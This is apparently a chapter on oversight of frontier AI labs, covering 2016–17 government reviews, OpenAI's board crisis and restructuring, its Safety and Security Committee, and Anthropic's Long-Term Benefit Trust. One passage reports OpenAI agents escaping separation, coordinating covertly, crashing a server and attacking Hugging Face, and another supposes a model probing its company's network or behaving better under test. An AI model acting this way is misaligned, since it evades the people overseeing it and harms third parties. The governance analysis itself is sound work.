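Support for research survived the change of president much better. Federal spending on unclassified research in AI and related technologies had grown by more than 40% since 2015, according to Federal News Network's *White House AI task force to give industry ‘resources and the freedom to explore’*. Both administrations wanted the United States to lead in AI, so this recommendation never depended on concern about AGI.

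### The case for light regulation

Most people who commented on regulation told the White House that broad rules for AI research would be a mistake at that stage. They preferred to adapt existing rules, such as those on vehicle safety. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that nobody had quantified the risk of a runaway AI and that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". He added that private groups such as OpenAI were already thinking about the serious concerns.

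In its response, the US Chamber of Commerce attributed fears of rogue AI to the idea that machines could become conscious. Soares worried in his submission that a machine might pursue a badly chosen goal too effectively, which it could do without being conscious.

Hassabis, too, said in a 2015 BBC interview that it was "much too early to think about regulation", although he and his co-founders had insisted on an ethics board when they sold DeepMind. *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage and Bryson, 2016) quotes him alongside Andrew McAfee, a writer on technology and the economy, who thought it "way too early for explicit AI policy". The paper describes two common reasons for waiting: AI is still at an early stage, and bad policy could hold back its benefits.

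Brundage and Bryson rejected both. AI already ran search engines and navigation for billions of people, and governments already had a patchwork of policies that affected it, from research grants to drone rules. Policy also includes more than restrictions. For instance, governments can fund safety research or set standards that help companies work together.

Their first reply is less convincing for AGI, because the success of search engines does not show what rules a much more capable system would need. Their better answer for AGI was that, although nobody knew whether or when AI would compete with people across most kinds of thinking, this uncertainty did not justify ignoring the possibility. They wanted the government to study a range of possible futures and prepare for all of them.

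Brundage and Bryson also supported expanding Calo's proposal into a Federal AI and Robotics Commission that would coordinate policy and build expertise. Companies paid AI experts far more than the government did, so they suggested easier hiring rules and an "AI Extension Service", modelled partly on the services that advise farmers. Its experts would help charities, local governments and small businesses use AI. The experts would get interesting work, and the government would gain people who understood the technology. The White House also wanted more expertise, but within existing agencies.

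Brundage and Bryson's approach was fairly light apart from the new agencies. They did not propose that the commission license or stop AGI projects.

### The British and European proposals

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee began its inquiry in March 2016, after the government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. The committee received 67 written submissions and visited DeepMind. Its report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), came out on 12 October, the same day as the White House review.

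Bostrom's institute and three allied groups suggested a commission like Mary Warnock's inquiry into the ethics of IVF in the early 1980s. This was an ambitious proposal, because Warnock's inquiry led to a regulator that licenses clinics and embryo research. Others wanted much less, and the industry group techUK warned that too much regulation could stifle innovation. Geoff Mulgan, head of the innovation foundation Nesta, had complained that "it's currently no-one's job to work out what needs to be done".

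The MPs thought it was too soon for rules covering the whole field. They recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The commission would set out principles for developing and using AI, and advise the government on any regulation needed to limit its "progression". Its members would include lawyers, philosophers, scientists, people from industry and members of the public. The remit covered "potential developments", so the commission could have chosen to examine long-term risk, although the remit did not name AGI.

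The Turing Institute wrote to the MPs about the idea on 21 October, and the government published its response on 16 January 2017, according to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*. The government never set up the commission in that form. In November 2017 it instead announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, also an advisory body.

The European Parliament passed its resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), by a large majority on 16 February. Its members wanted a law on civil liability for damage caused by robots, and a voluntary code of conduct for researchers and designers. They also asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to consider creating an agency for robotics and AI, with a proper budget and staff. The agency would supply public authorities with technical, ethical and regulatory expertise, but its proposed tasks did not include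 long-term risk.

EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) explains that the Commission could refuse but had to give its reasons. The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics* reports one reply to the Parliament, which was that EU rules on machinery and product safety already applied to robots. This was a reasonable answer for a faulty factory robot, but it did not address an AGI that was not yet on sale. The Commission did not create the agency, and the EU did not pass a general law on AI until 2024.

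### Which conditions the reviews addressed

| Condition | What the reviews proposed |
|---|---|
| Information | The White House asked companies for voluntary updates on their progress. |
| Competence | All three addressed this, through experts in American agencies, a mixed British commission and a European agency with its own staff. |
| Authority to stop | None proposed a body that could halt AGI research. The British commission could have advised on limits. |
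| Independence | Partly addressed. The American subcommittee consisted of government officials, while the British commission would have included people from industry. |
| Durability | The MPs wanted a standing commission. The American monitoring depended on whoever was in the White House. |
| Reach over rivals | The White House wanted to monitor and talk to other countries. The European agency would have served every EU member. |
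| Accountability of the overseer | Barely addressed. The MPs wanted a wide public dialogue, and the White House left public reporting to the subcommittee's judgment. |
| Ability to revise the rules | The White House wanted the subcommittee to update its milestones, but there were no rules attached to them. |

The American subcommittee continued to exist after its assignment to watch for AGI ended. The assignment was only a recommendation, so a new administration could drop it without announcing anything. A law requiring an annual report to Congress would have been harder to abandon quietly, but Congress could still have stopped paying for the work, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment.

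## OpenAI and the nonprofit that controls it

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman and several others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that would build AI for everyone's benefit. Its board had full legal control from the start, whereas DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for a board that could overrule the company. OpenAI's board used its control to dismiss the chief executive in November 2023.

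### Why the founders chose a nonprofit

Many of the founders' messages became public through Musk's later lawsuit. On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that there was almost certainly no way to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. He suggested that a nonprofit could hold the technology for the world while paying its staff much as a startup would. A month later he proposed that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, should decide how to use the technology whenever the right use wasn't obvious.

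A nonprofit suited this plan because it has no shareholders who can demand that it sell a profitable but dangerous product. A rival also can't simply buy it, the way Google had bought DeepMind the year before. But Altman's five people would have answered to nobody, much like the founders who reportedly sat on DeepMind's ethics board.

The question of control came up again in 2017, when the founders realised they would need billions of dollars for computers. They discussed starting a for-profit company, and by OpenAI's account Musk wanted a majority of the shares and the job of chief executive. In September, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that his terms could give him absolute control over AGI. They reminded him that OpenAI was supposed to prevent an AGI dictatorship, whether by Hassabis or anyone else. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to keeping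 it a nonprofit, and he left the board in February 2018.

OpenAI published a charter two months later. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and said that OpenAI's main duty was to humanity. It also made an unusual promise that if a careful project with good values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

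In the 2013 race model, teams that don't mind who wins have no reason to cut corners, and the charter in effect promised that attitude toward a careful rival. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether the rival was careful enough, when it had a great deal to lose by saying yes. According to Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), a review by lawyers and campaigners critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the promise was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026, but the company had given little indication of how it now regarded that promise.

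### The 2019 structure

OpenAI's founders had announced $1 billion in pledges, but donors gave only about $130 million in total. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take money from investors, in three layers:

- The nonprofit was at the top. Its directors chose new directors and could remove one another, and nobody else could remove them.
- The nonprofit fully owned a small management firm, which ran the new company. The board could therefore hire and fire the chief executive.
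- Investors and employees held claims on the company's profits up to a fixed limit, but had no vote on who ran it.

The first investors could receive at most 100 times their money. For a $10 million investment the limit was $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get anything above that. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

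Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and had committed about $13 billion by 2023, but had no seat on the board. It also supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained and ran its models.

### Four days in November 2023

The nonprofit had six directors in November 2023. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026) but gave no examples.

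Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft soon offered jobs to him, Altman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board resigned, and Sutskever, who by then regretted his vote, signed it too. Many employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed.

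The directors had acted within their legal powers, and nobody could legally reverse their decision. If they had held out, they would still have controlled OpenAI's models and contracts, but almost everyone who knew how to improve the models would have been at Microsoft. Microsoft had ordinary shareholders and no charter like OpenAI's. Even a director who cared only about safety could reasonably have decided that this was worse than taking Altman back.

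The board made this outcome more likely by acting without preparation. It gave Microsoft almost no notice, went through two interim chief executives in three days, and never showed the staff its evidence. It might have kept enough of the staff to survive if it had lined up a permanent successor, explained its decision clearly in public and promised to protect the share sale. It would still have had to persuade people whose savings depended on OpenAI's growth. Staff pressure had already ended Google's advisory council in 2019, but that council had no power, while the board that OpenAI's employees defeated in less than a week had full legal control.

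### Was it about safety?

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to Stokel-Walker, the review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal. In its March 2024 summary, OpenAI added that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full report.

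In a podcast interview that May, Toner said Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had sometimes misrepresented what was happening in the company. She said the directors had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also said he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes were working. She and McCauley wrote in The Economist that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

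These accounts differ less than they appear to. The reviewers asked whether a particular danger had prompted the dismissal, and apparently none had. But part-time directors learn about safety mostly from the chief executive and his staff. If Toner is right that Altman's information about safety was unreliable, the directors could no longer oversee safety, even if every product was safe at the time. An investigation found no need to remove Altman, and he kept his job, so Toner's account remains disputed.

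### From the first plan to the final one

In May 2024 OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee, which according to VentureBeat included many of its current directors. Several senior safety researchers had recently left the company. Altman was on the committee at first, but that September the board made it independent of management, with Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair.

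The company meanwhile wanted a more conventional structure. Fortune reported that a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended in part on OpenAI completing a restructuring by the end of 2025, and that a group of former employees had asked the authorities to step in. OpenAI first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business altogether, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, pushed for a different plan.

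They could do so because American states supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's intended beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Two state officials with no particular responsibility for AI therefore had more influence over OpenAI's structure than any federal agency.

OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation held 26%, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation would receive more shares if the share price had risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

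The foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it alone the right to appoint the company's directors. This right does not depend on its 26% stake, so the foundation could sell some of its ordinary shares to pay for grants without losing control of the board.

### The agreement with California

Bonta put his conditions in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a six-page contract with OpenAI. Most of the provisions that matter for oversight leave something unresolved.

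| Provision | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them. | The foundation's board may decide to give up the Class N shares. |
| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. | The agreement does not define a safety and security issue. |
| The Safety and Security Committee gets an "effective approval right" over what the company does on safety and security. | The right itself is in a separate contract, which OpenAI has not published. |
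| The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. | The provision mentions halting releases, but not halting training or internal use. |
| Most of the company's directors must be independent. | The company's board decides which relationships would compromise a director's judgment. |
| The attorney general gets 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control or of the company's mission. | He has a right to information and paid experts, but no express veto. |

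The fourth provision is stronger than it may look, because it lets the committee hold back a model that has passed every test. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, Altman or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Without the agreement, he could answer an objection from the committee by pointing to the test results. The committee's power is useful if the tests are out of date, or if the committee suspects that a model behaves better in tests than it will in use.

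The gap about training also matters. If engineers found an unreleased model probing the company's own network, blocking its release would not stop it. The committee oversees "model development" as well as deployment, so it could argue that its approval right covers a pause in training. The company could reply that the agreement explicitly mentions only releases. The unpublished contract may settle the question.

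The foundation has sole power to appoint directors, but the agreement does not call its power to remove them sole, and Not For Private Gain's *November Update* describes that power as non-exclusive. If shareholders can also remove directors, they could dismiss one who kept voting against profitable releases. The foundation would choose the replacement, but the threat of dismissal might still make some directors more accommodating to shareholders.

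Neither party can end the agreement without the other's written consent, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute. This makes it much more durable than Google's AI Principles, which Google rewrote on its own. It is also public, unlike DeepMind's agreement with Google. But an attorney general has to be willing to enforce it, and a future one might care less about AI.

### Stronger than the first plan, weaker than the old structure

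Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the terms protect the public better than the earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that the Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett also expected the committee to have a "pretty active role". Both are clearly right if the terms are compared with a foundation that had money but no say over models.

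The current structure compares less well with the one from 2019, when the board ran the whole enterprise and could put the mission first in every decision. The company's directors now have to put the mission first only on safety and security, and can weigh profits in everything else. A plan to release models twice as often, for example, would affect both safety and revenue, so the directors' duty could depend on how they classified it. The company has not explained publicly how it separates safety and security decisions from others.

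Investors also no longer have a limit on their profits. Under the old rules, every dollar above the limit would have gone to the nonprofit. Now the foundation gets about a quarter, plus whatever the extra shares bring. If OpenAI became worth $50 trillion, a hundred times its value in October 2025, a 26% stake would be worth $13 trillion, and other shareholders would hold most of the remaining $37 trillion. The limit existed partly to prevent so much wealth and influence from ending up in few hands.

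Not For Private Gain called the restructuring a major loss for the public overall, but said the most important concession the attorneys general won was the duty to put the mission first on safety issues. That seems a fair summary of the text, though whether the duty has any effect depends on the people who carry it out.

### Two boards with mostly the same members

When the restructuring took effect, seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Altman but not Kolter, also sat on the company's board. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the financial company BNY would join both boards. Both run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI, according to Not For Private Gain.

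The overlap between the two boards is a problem because one is supposed to supervise the other. To remove the company's board for neglecting safety, most of the foundation's directors would have to conclude that they had made a mistake and vote to remove themselves. Aprill thought it would be "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits", and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman.

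OpenAI defends the arrangement as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". This defense has some merit, because a director who attends the company's meetings hears about a new model early, whereas a separate board might hear only what the company chose to tell it. The directors of 2023 had complained about that problem. But OpenAI could have kept this benefit without the conflict by giving every foundation director the same rights as Kolter, who may attend all the company's board meetings as an observer and receives the same information as its directors.

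The agreement requires the foundation to have, within a year of the restructuring, a second director who serves only on its board. In September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who also joined the Safety and Security Committee. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on making AI behave as intended, and he helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers.

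Christiano's arrival satisfied Delaware's version of the condition, which requires two directors who are not on the company's board. California's version refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP is the nonprofit), which, read strictly, could mean someone who was already on the board in October 2025. OpenAI had written that a second director would "transition" to serving only the foundation. Bonta may well accept Christiano, but adding a new member did not reduce the number of directors who sit on both boards. Assuming nobody else has left, that is still nine of the foundation's eleven directors.

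In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. These were personal estimates, and he did not claim to have a precise model behind them. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

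Christiano is also a senior adviser at the US government's centre for testing AI models, where he has recused himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This avoids a conflict of interest, but his seat on OpenAI's board means the government loses one of its best-qualified people for evaluating models.

### The committee's record

The fullest public account of the committee came in May 2026, when Kolter testified in a lawsuit that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's questions had held up a release on many other occasions, and that nobody at the company had resisted. Neither DeepMind's ethics board nor Google's council of outside advisers has a comparable record.

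It's hard to know how much this proves, because Kolter did not identify the models or the reasons for the delays. A delay could have been three days for a missing test report or two months for a serious fault. The lack of resistance might mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked it to give up much. The committee has not yet faced a conflict like the one in 2023, when the chief executive and most of the staff opposed the board.

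The escape of OpenAI's agents in summer 2026 was a harder test, and it happened before any release. On 12 May, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began communicating on an improvised message board inside the company. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the evaluations three days later. About 700 agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible.

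Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this before the attack. The company later said the committee would oversee the investigation. In a letter to Altman on 9 September, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked when the committee had been informed and whether the company had ever rejected the committee's recommendations. He also cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had limited the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, to data from one week. Other researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts by the agents on an abandoned German website.

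The committee may lack the people to follow events like these. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company, although it had hired staff to give out grants. OpenAI has to lend the foundation any employees it reasonably needs, free of charge. That would help with technical questions, but a borrowed engineer who criticised a colleague's model would later return to working for the company. A dozen investigators on the foundation's own payroll would cost a tiny fraction of its wealth, which was close to $200 billion by September 2026.

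Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff and may not have meant to describe the nonprofit's whole role, but he left out its job under the agreement, which is to check whether the company ensures safety.

### Musk's lawsuit

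This testimony came from the trial of a lawsuit Musk filed in 2024 to hold OpenAI to its original purpose. Musk had given $38 million in the early years and accused Altman and Brockman of turning to making money behind his back, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over the building and sells the Picassos, the Daily Journal reported. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk's donations had no conditions attached and that the company had needed to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

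On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors decided unanimously that Musk had sued too late (Michigan Public, 2026). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case. The verdict form covered only the deadline (The Decoder, 2026), so the court made no finding on whether the founders had misused a charity. Musk said he would appeal. The judge suggested that this would be difficult, because the date by which he should have sued was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer (Fortune, 2026).

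Musk was an awkward defender of the nonprofit, since he had wanted control of a for-profit version himself in 2017 and ran a competitor by the time of the trial. But the result still bears on whether donors can enforce a laboratory's promises. Because OpenAI changed in steps over about eight years, a donor would have had little evidence of harm at the first step and might have been too late to sue once the harm was obvious. The attorneys general are better placed, since they can demand information and do not need to be donors.

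### Three dismissals

OpenAI's employees may be the committee's best source of independent information, so a dispute in October 2026 matters for oversight whoever was right. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 9 October it said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details of what they had done.

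The three gave a different account of their dismissals in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company had objected to the way he communicated with METR, and replied that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep it possible to monitor AI systems, and the letter said he had been careful to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

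Both sides could be partly right. A laboratory has good reasons to restrict what its staff share, since a leaked detail could help someone steal or misuse a model. But a person can break such a restriction while doing honest safety work. An outsider can't judge the case without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policy allowed.

The effect on other employees does not depend on the answer. After the dismissals, an engineer who notices that an evaluation is going wrong and considers telling an outside auditor is safest, for her career, keeping quiet until someone gives her written permission. The Safety and Security Committee could reduce this problem by reviewing the case itself and publishing a short finding with the sensitive parts removed. It could also give employees a direct way to reach Kolter or Christiano, who do not sit on the company's board.

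### The two boards against the eight conditions

The table compares the board that dismissed Altman with the committee three years later.

| Condition | Nonprofit board, November 2023 | Safety and Security Committee, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Weak. The directors relied on a chief executive they no longer trusted. | Partly met. The chair sees what the company's board sees, but may not have heard about the agents in time. |
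| Competence | Partly met. Sutskever was a leading researcher, but worked for the company. | Better. Kolter and Christiano are experts, though with no known staff of their own. |
| Authority to stop | Met in law. The board controlled the whole company. | Met for releases, with two formal delays. Unclear for training and internal use. |
| Independence | Partly met. Half the directors worked for OpenAI. | Partly met. Kolter and Christiano serve only the foundation, and any other members also sit on the company's board. |
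| Durability | Not met. Most of the directors who used the power lost their seats within days. | Better on paper, because OpenAI cannot end the agreement alone. Untested in a serious conflict. |
| Reach over rivals | Not met. | Not met. |
| Accountability of the overseer | Weak. The board barely explained its decision, and no outsider could remove a director. | Partly met. Two attorneys general can ask questions, but the committee does not publish its reasons. |
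| Ability to revise the rules | Met. The board could change any policy. | Partly met. The committee can demand more than the company's own thresholds require. |

OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, which would test the committee's durability. The Class N shares should still let the foundation appoint directors, although Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm this and to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would survive. Either way, pressure from staff would probably grow. In 2023 employees feared losing one planned share sale, but in a listed company the value of their savings could fall within minutes of the committee halting a release.

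## Anthropic and its Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, ahead of OpenAI. Its seven founders had left OpenAI in 2020 and chose a different kind of overseer for their own company. A small trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, and no nonprofit controls the company. The trust's members are supposed to have no financial stake in Anthropic.

### How the trust works

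In 2023 Anthropic created a class of shares, Class T, for the trust alone to hold. The shares pay nothing and carry no vote on ordinary shareholder questions, but they let the trust elect and remove directors. The number of directors the trust could elect grew over time and as the company raised money, and is now four out of seven.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They don't gain financially when Anthropic releases a model early. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so the chief executive can't decline to reappoint a trustee who objects to an early release.

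Four trustees were in office in October 2026, and the fifth seat was empty. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists them:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the US government on national security

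Anthropic's share prospectus denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). If the trustees thought a new model was dangerous, they could not order the company to hold it back. They would have to persuade their four directors to do so, or replace them with people who would. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, can halt a release itself.

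Anthropic does have to tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gives the trust's directors a chance to prevent them. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer loops, reports this from the company's certificate of incorporation, the public document that sets out its share classes and their powers.

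### The duty to balance

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the last version of the prospectus before the sale, says the company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a specific public purpose. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

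This duty protects directors more than it constrains them. In an ordinary Delaware company, shareholders might sue directors who gave up $5 billion of sales purely to protect the public. Anthropic's directors could answer that the law required them to consider the public. But the law does not specify how much weight to give each interest, so they could also defend releasing the model on the grounds that it would speed up medical research.

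Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. Under Delaware law, those suing must together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, either 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. In May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), so 2% would have been worth about $19 billion. Going public therefore made it much easier for shareholders to bring such a suit.

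Winning would still be difficult. Delaware courts treat directors as having done their duty if their decision was informed, free of conflicts of interest, and not so bad that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Suppose engineers warn the board that a model has a 1% chance of enabling a major cyberattack, and the board approves the model anyway after a long discussion. A judge would probably ask whether the directors had read the warning and whether any of them had a conflict, and would not decide whether 1% was too high.

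People who own no shares cannot sue over the duty, although they could sue over an actual injury. Anthropic isn't a charity, so no attorney general represents the public there the way Delaware's does at OpenAI's nonprofit.

The company could also stop being a public benefit corporation. By default, Delaware law requires the board to propose the change and a majority of shareholder votes to approve it, though a company's certificate can require more. The founders have held a majority of the votes since the offering, but the trust's directors could refuse to propose the change.

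### The founders' share

The offering left Anthropic with five classes of shares. Only Classes A and N give their holders a claim on the company's wealth.

| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | 49.9% of general votes, however many shares there are |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |
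| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes |
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes four directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few specified matters |

The general votes include the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president and board chair, hold two of those seats. The third was still unfilled in late September, according to a Reuters report that Ya Libnan carried as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). Before the offering, investors who held preferred shares elected the director for that seat, but the founders now control it.

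The founders' share of the votes is far larger than their share of the company. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owned about 240 million Class A shares. A fund that Anthropic set up for public benefit held 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion. The seven founders therefore owned about 10%. If they keep their pledge to give away 80% of their shares, they will own about 2% of Anthropic and still cast 50.1% of the votes.

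A majority of the founders directs the entire 50.1% voting share, so four people can outvote all the public shareholders. If no majority agrees, the Class F votes follow the split among Class A holders. A founder drops out of the group by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. The voting share ends once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, but if exactly three remain, two of them could still direct it.

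Special shares for founders are common. In 2025, 41% of companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock. The usual complaint is that these shares let founders waste other people's money. At Anthropic, founders could also use their votes to defend either a costly safety decision or a reckless one against investors' objections. The votes don't make either decision more likely, and they leave much to the judgment of four people.

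### Committees and the years after the founders

Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under the rules of Nasdaq, where its shares trade, because one holder, the trust, elects most of its board. It therefore doesn't need an independent committee to nominate directors and oversee governance. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee.

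The trust's power exists to keep management in check, so it is odd that it allows a senior manager to help choose directors. The trust still elects its own four directors, so her position probably matters most for the other three seats. But the committee also deals with governance more generally, and an executive is badly placed to recommend stricter supervision of executives.

The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both appear to be trust-elected directors, and neither works for Anthropic. Narasimhan has useful experience of having a regulator hold back a profitable drug. But neither is an AI researcher, so they would need help to check a claim by Anthropic's engineers that a worrying test result was a flaw in the test.

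Once the founders' special share is gone, the directors will divide into three groups of similar size, serving three-year terms. Companies once used this arrangement, called a staggered board, to discourage hostile takeovers. If a buyer acquired most of Anthropic's voting shares, and each of the three seats outside the trust's control fell in a different group, the buyer would need three annual elections to fill them all. The buyer would still face four directors elected by the trust.

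Staggering directors' terms would also make it slower to replace a director who was merely lazy, which is why most large American companies now elect every director each year. This drawback is smaller than usual at Anthropic, since shareholders wouldn't control most of the board anyway. The trust would be the most powerful group left, so the choice of trustees will matter even more in twenty years than it does now.

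### Changing or dissolving the trust

The certificate in force in early October required the trust's consent, as well as large majorities of several other classes, to turn Class T into ordinary stock. loops found nothing in the certificate that let shareholders override the trust, and concluded that any way to dismantle the trust must be in its own agreement.

Anthropic announced in 2023 that a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, though it expected the trustees to agree to most changes. It called this a failsafe, because the trust was an experiment and might go wrong. The announcement did not give the size of the supermajority, which matters because a few large investors might be able to reach 60%, while 95% would be nearly impossible.

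The offering gave employees a say through Class E shares, which carry votes but have no economic value of their own. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. But Stokel-Walker describes the structure as very hard to change because several parties have to agree.

Both descriptions can be right, because getting thousands of employees to vote for a change in governance would be hard in an ordinary year but might take only a weekend in a crisis. In 2023 more than nine-tenths of OpenAI's employees turned against their board within days, although they had no vote. Anthropic's employees do have a vote, and many of them would also lose money if the trust's directors stopped a product and the share price fell.

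Employees could instead side with the trust. Some of them joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, and they may understand a dangerous model better than any trustee. But the executives the trust is supposed to check also decide whom to hire and fire, which gives them some influence over who holds the Class E votes.

The trust agreement was still unpublished on 7 October 2026, less than three weeks before Anthropic publicly filed its prospectus. A voting agreement that might restrict whom the trust can appoint was also unpublished, and the trust seems to be a party to it. loops thought both should already be public but accepted that the company might release them with the offering. American companies attach their certificates and most important contracts to a prospectus as exhibits, so the agreements would appear there.

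Anthropic has also planned for someone else getting hold of the Class T share. The directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions, which KSL reports as part of an effort to "preserve long-term flexibility". These provisions are a much weaker protection than the trust, because a new owner could appoint four directors who sincerely believed faster releases would benefit humanity, and a court would have little reason to disagree.

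### Voting on a delay

Suppose engineers find that a new model will sometimes help users attack a water system despite its safeguards. Fixing this would take three months and cost $5 billion in lost sales. The directors elected by the trust want to wait, while the other three want to release the model with extra monitoring.

| Board | Votes for and against delay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full, and the trust's four directors agree | 4–3 | Delay |
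| Full, but one of the four disagrees | 3–4 | Release |
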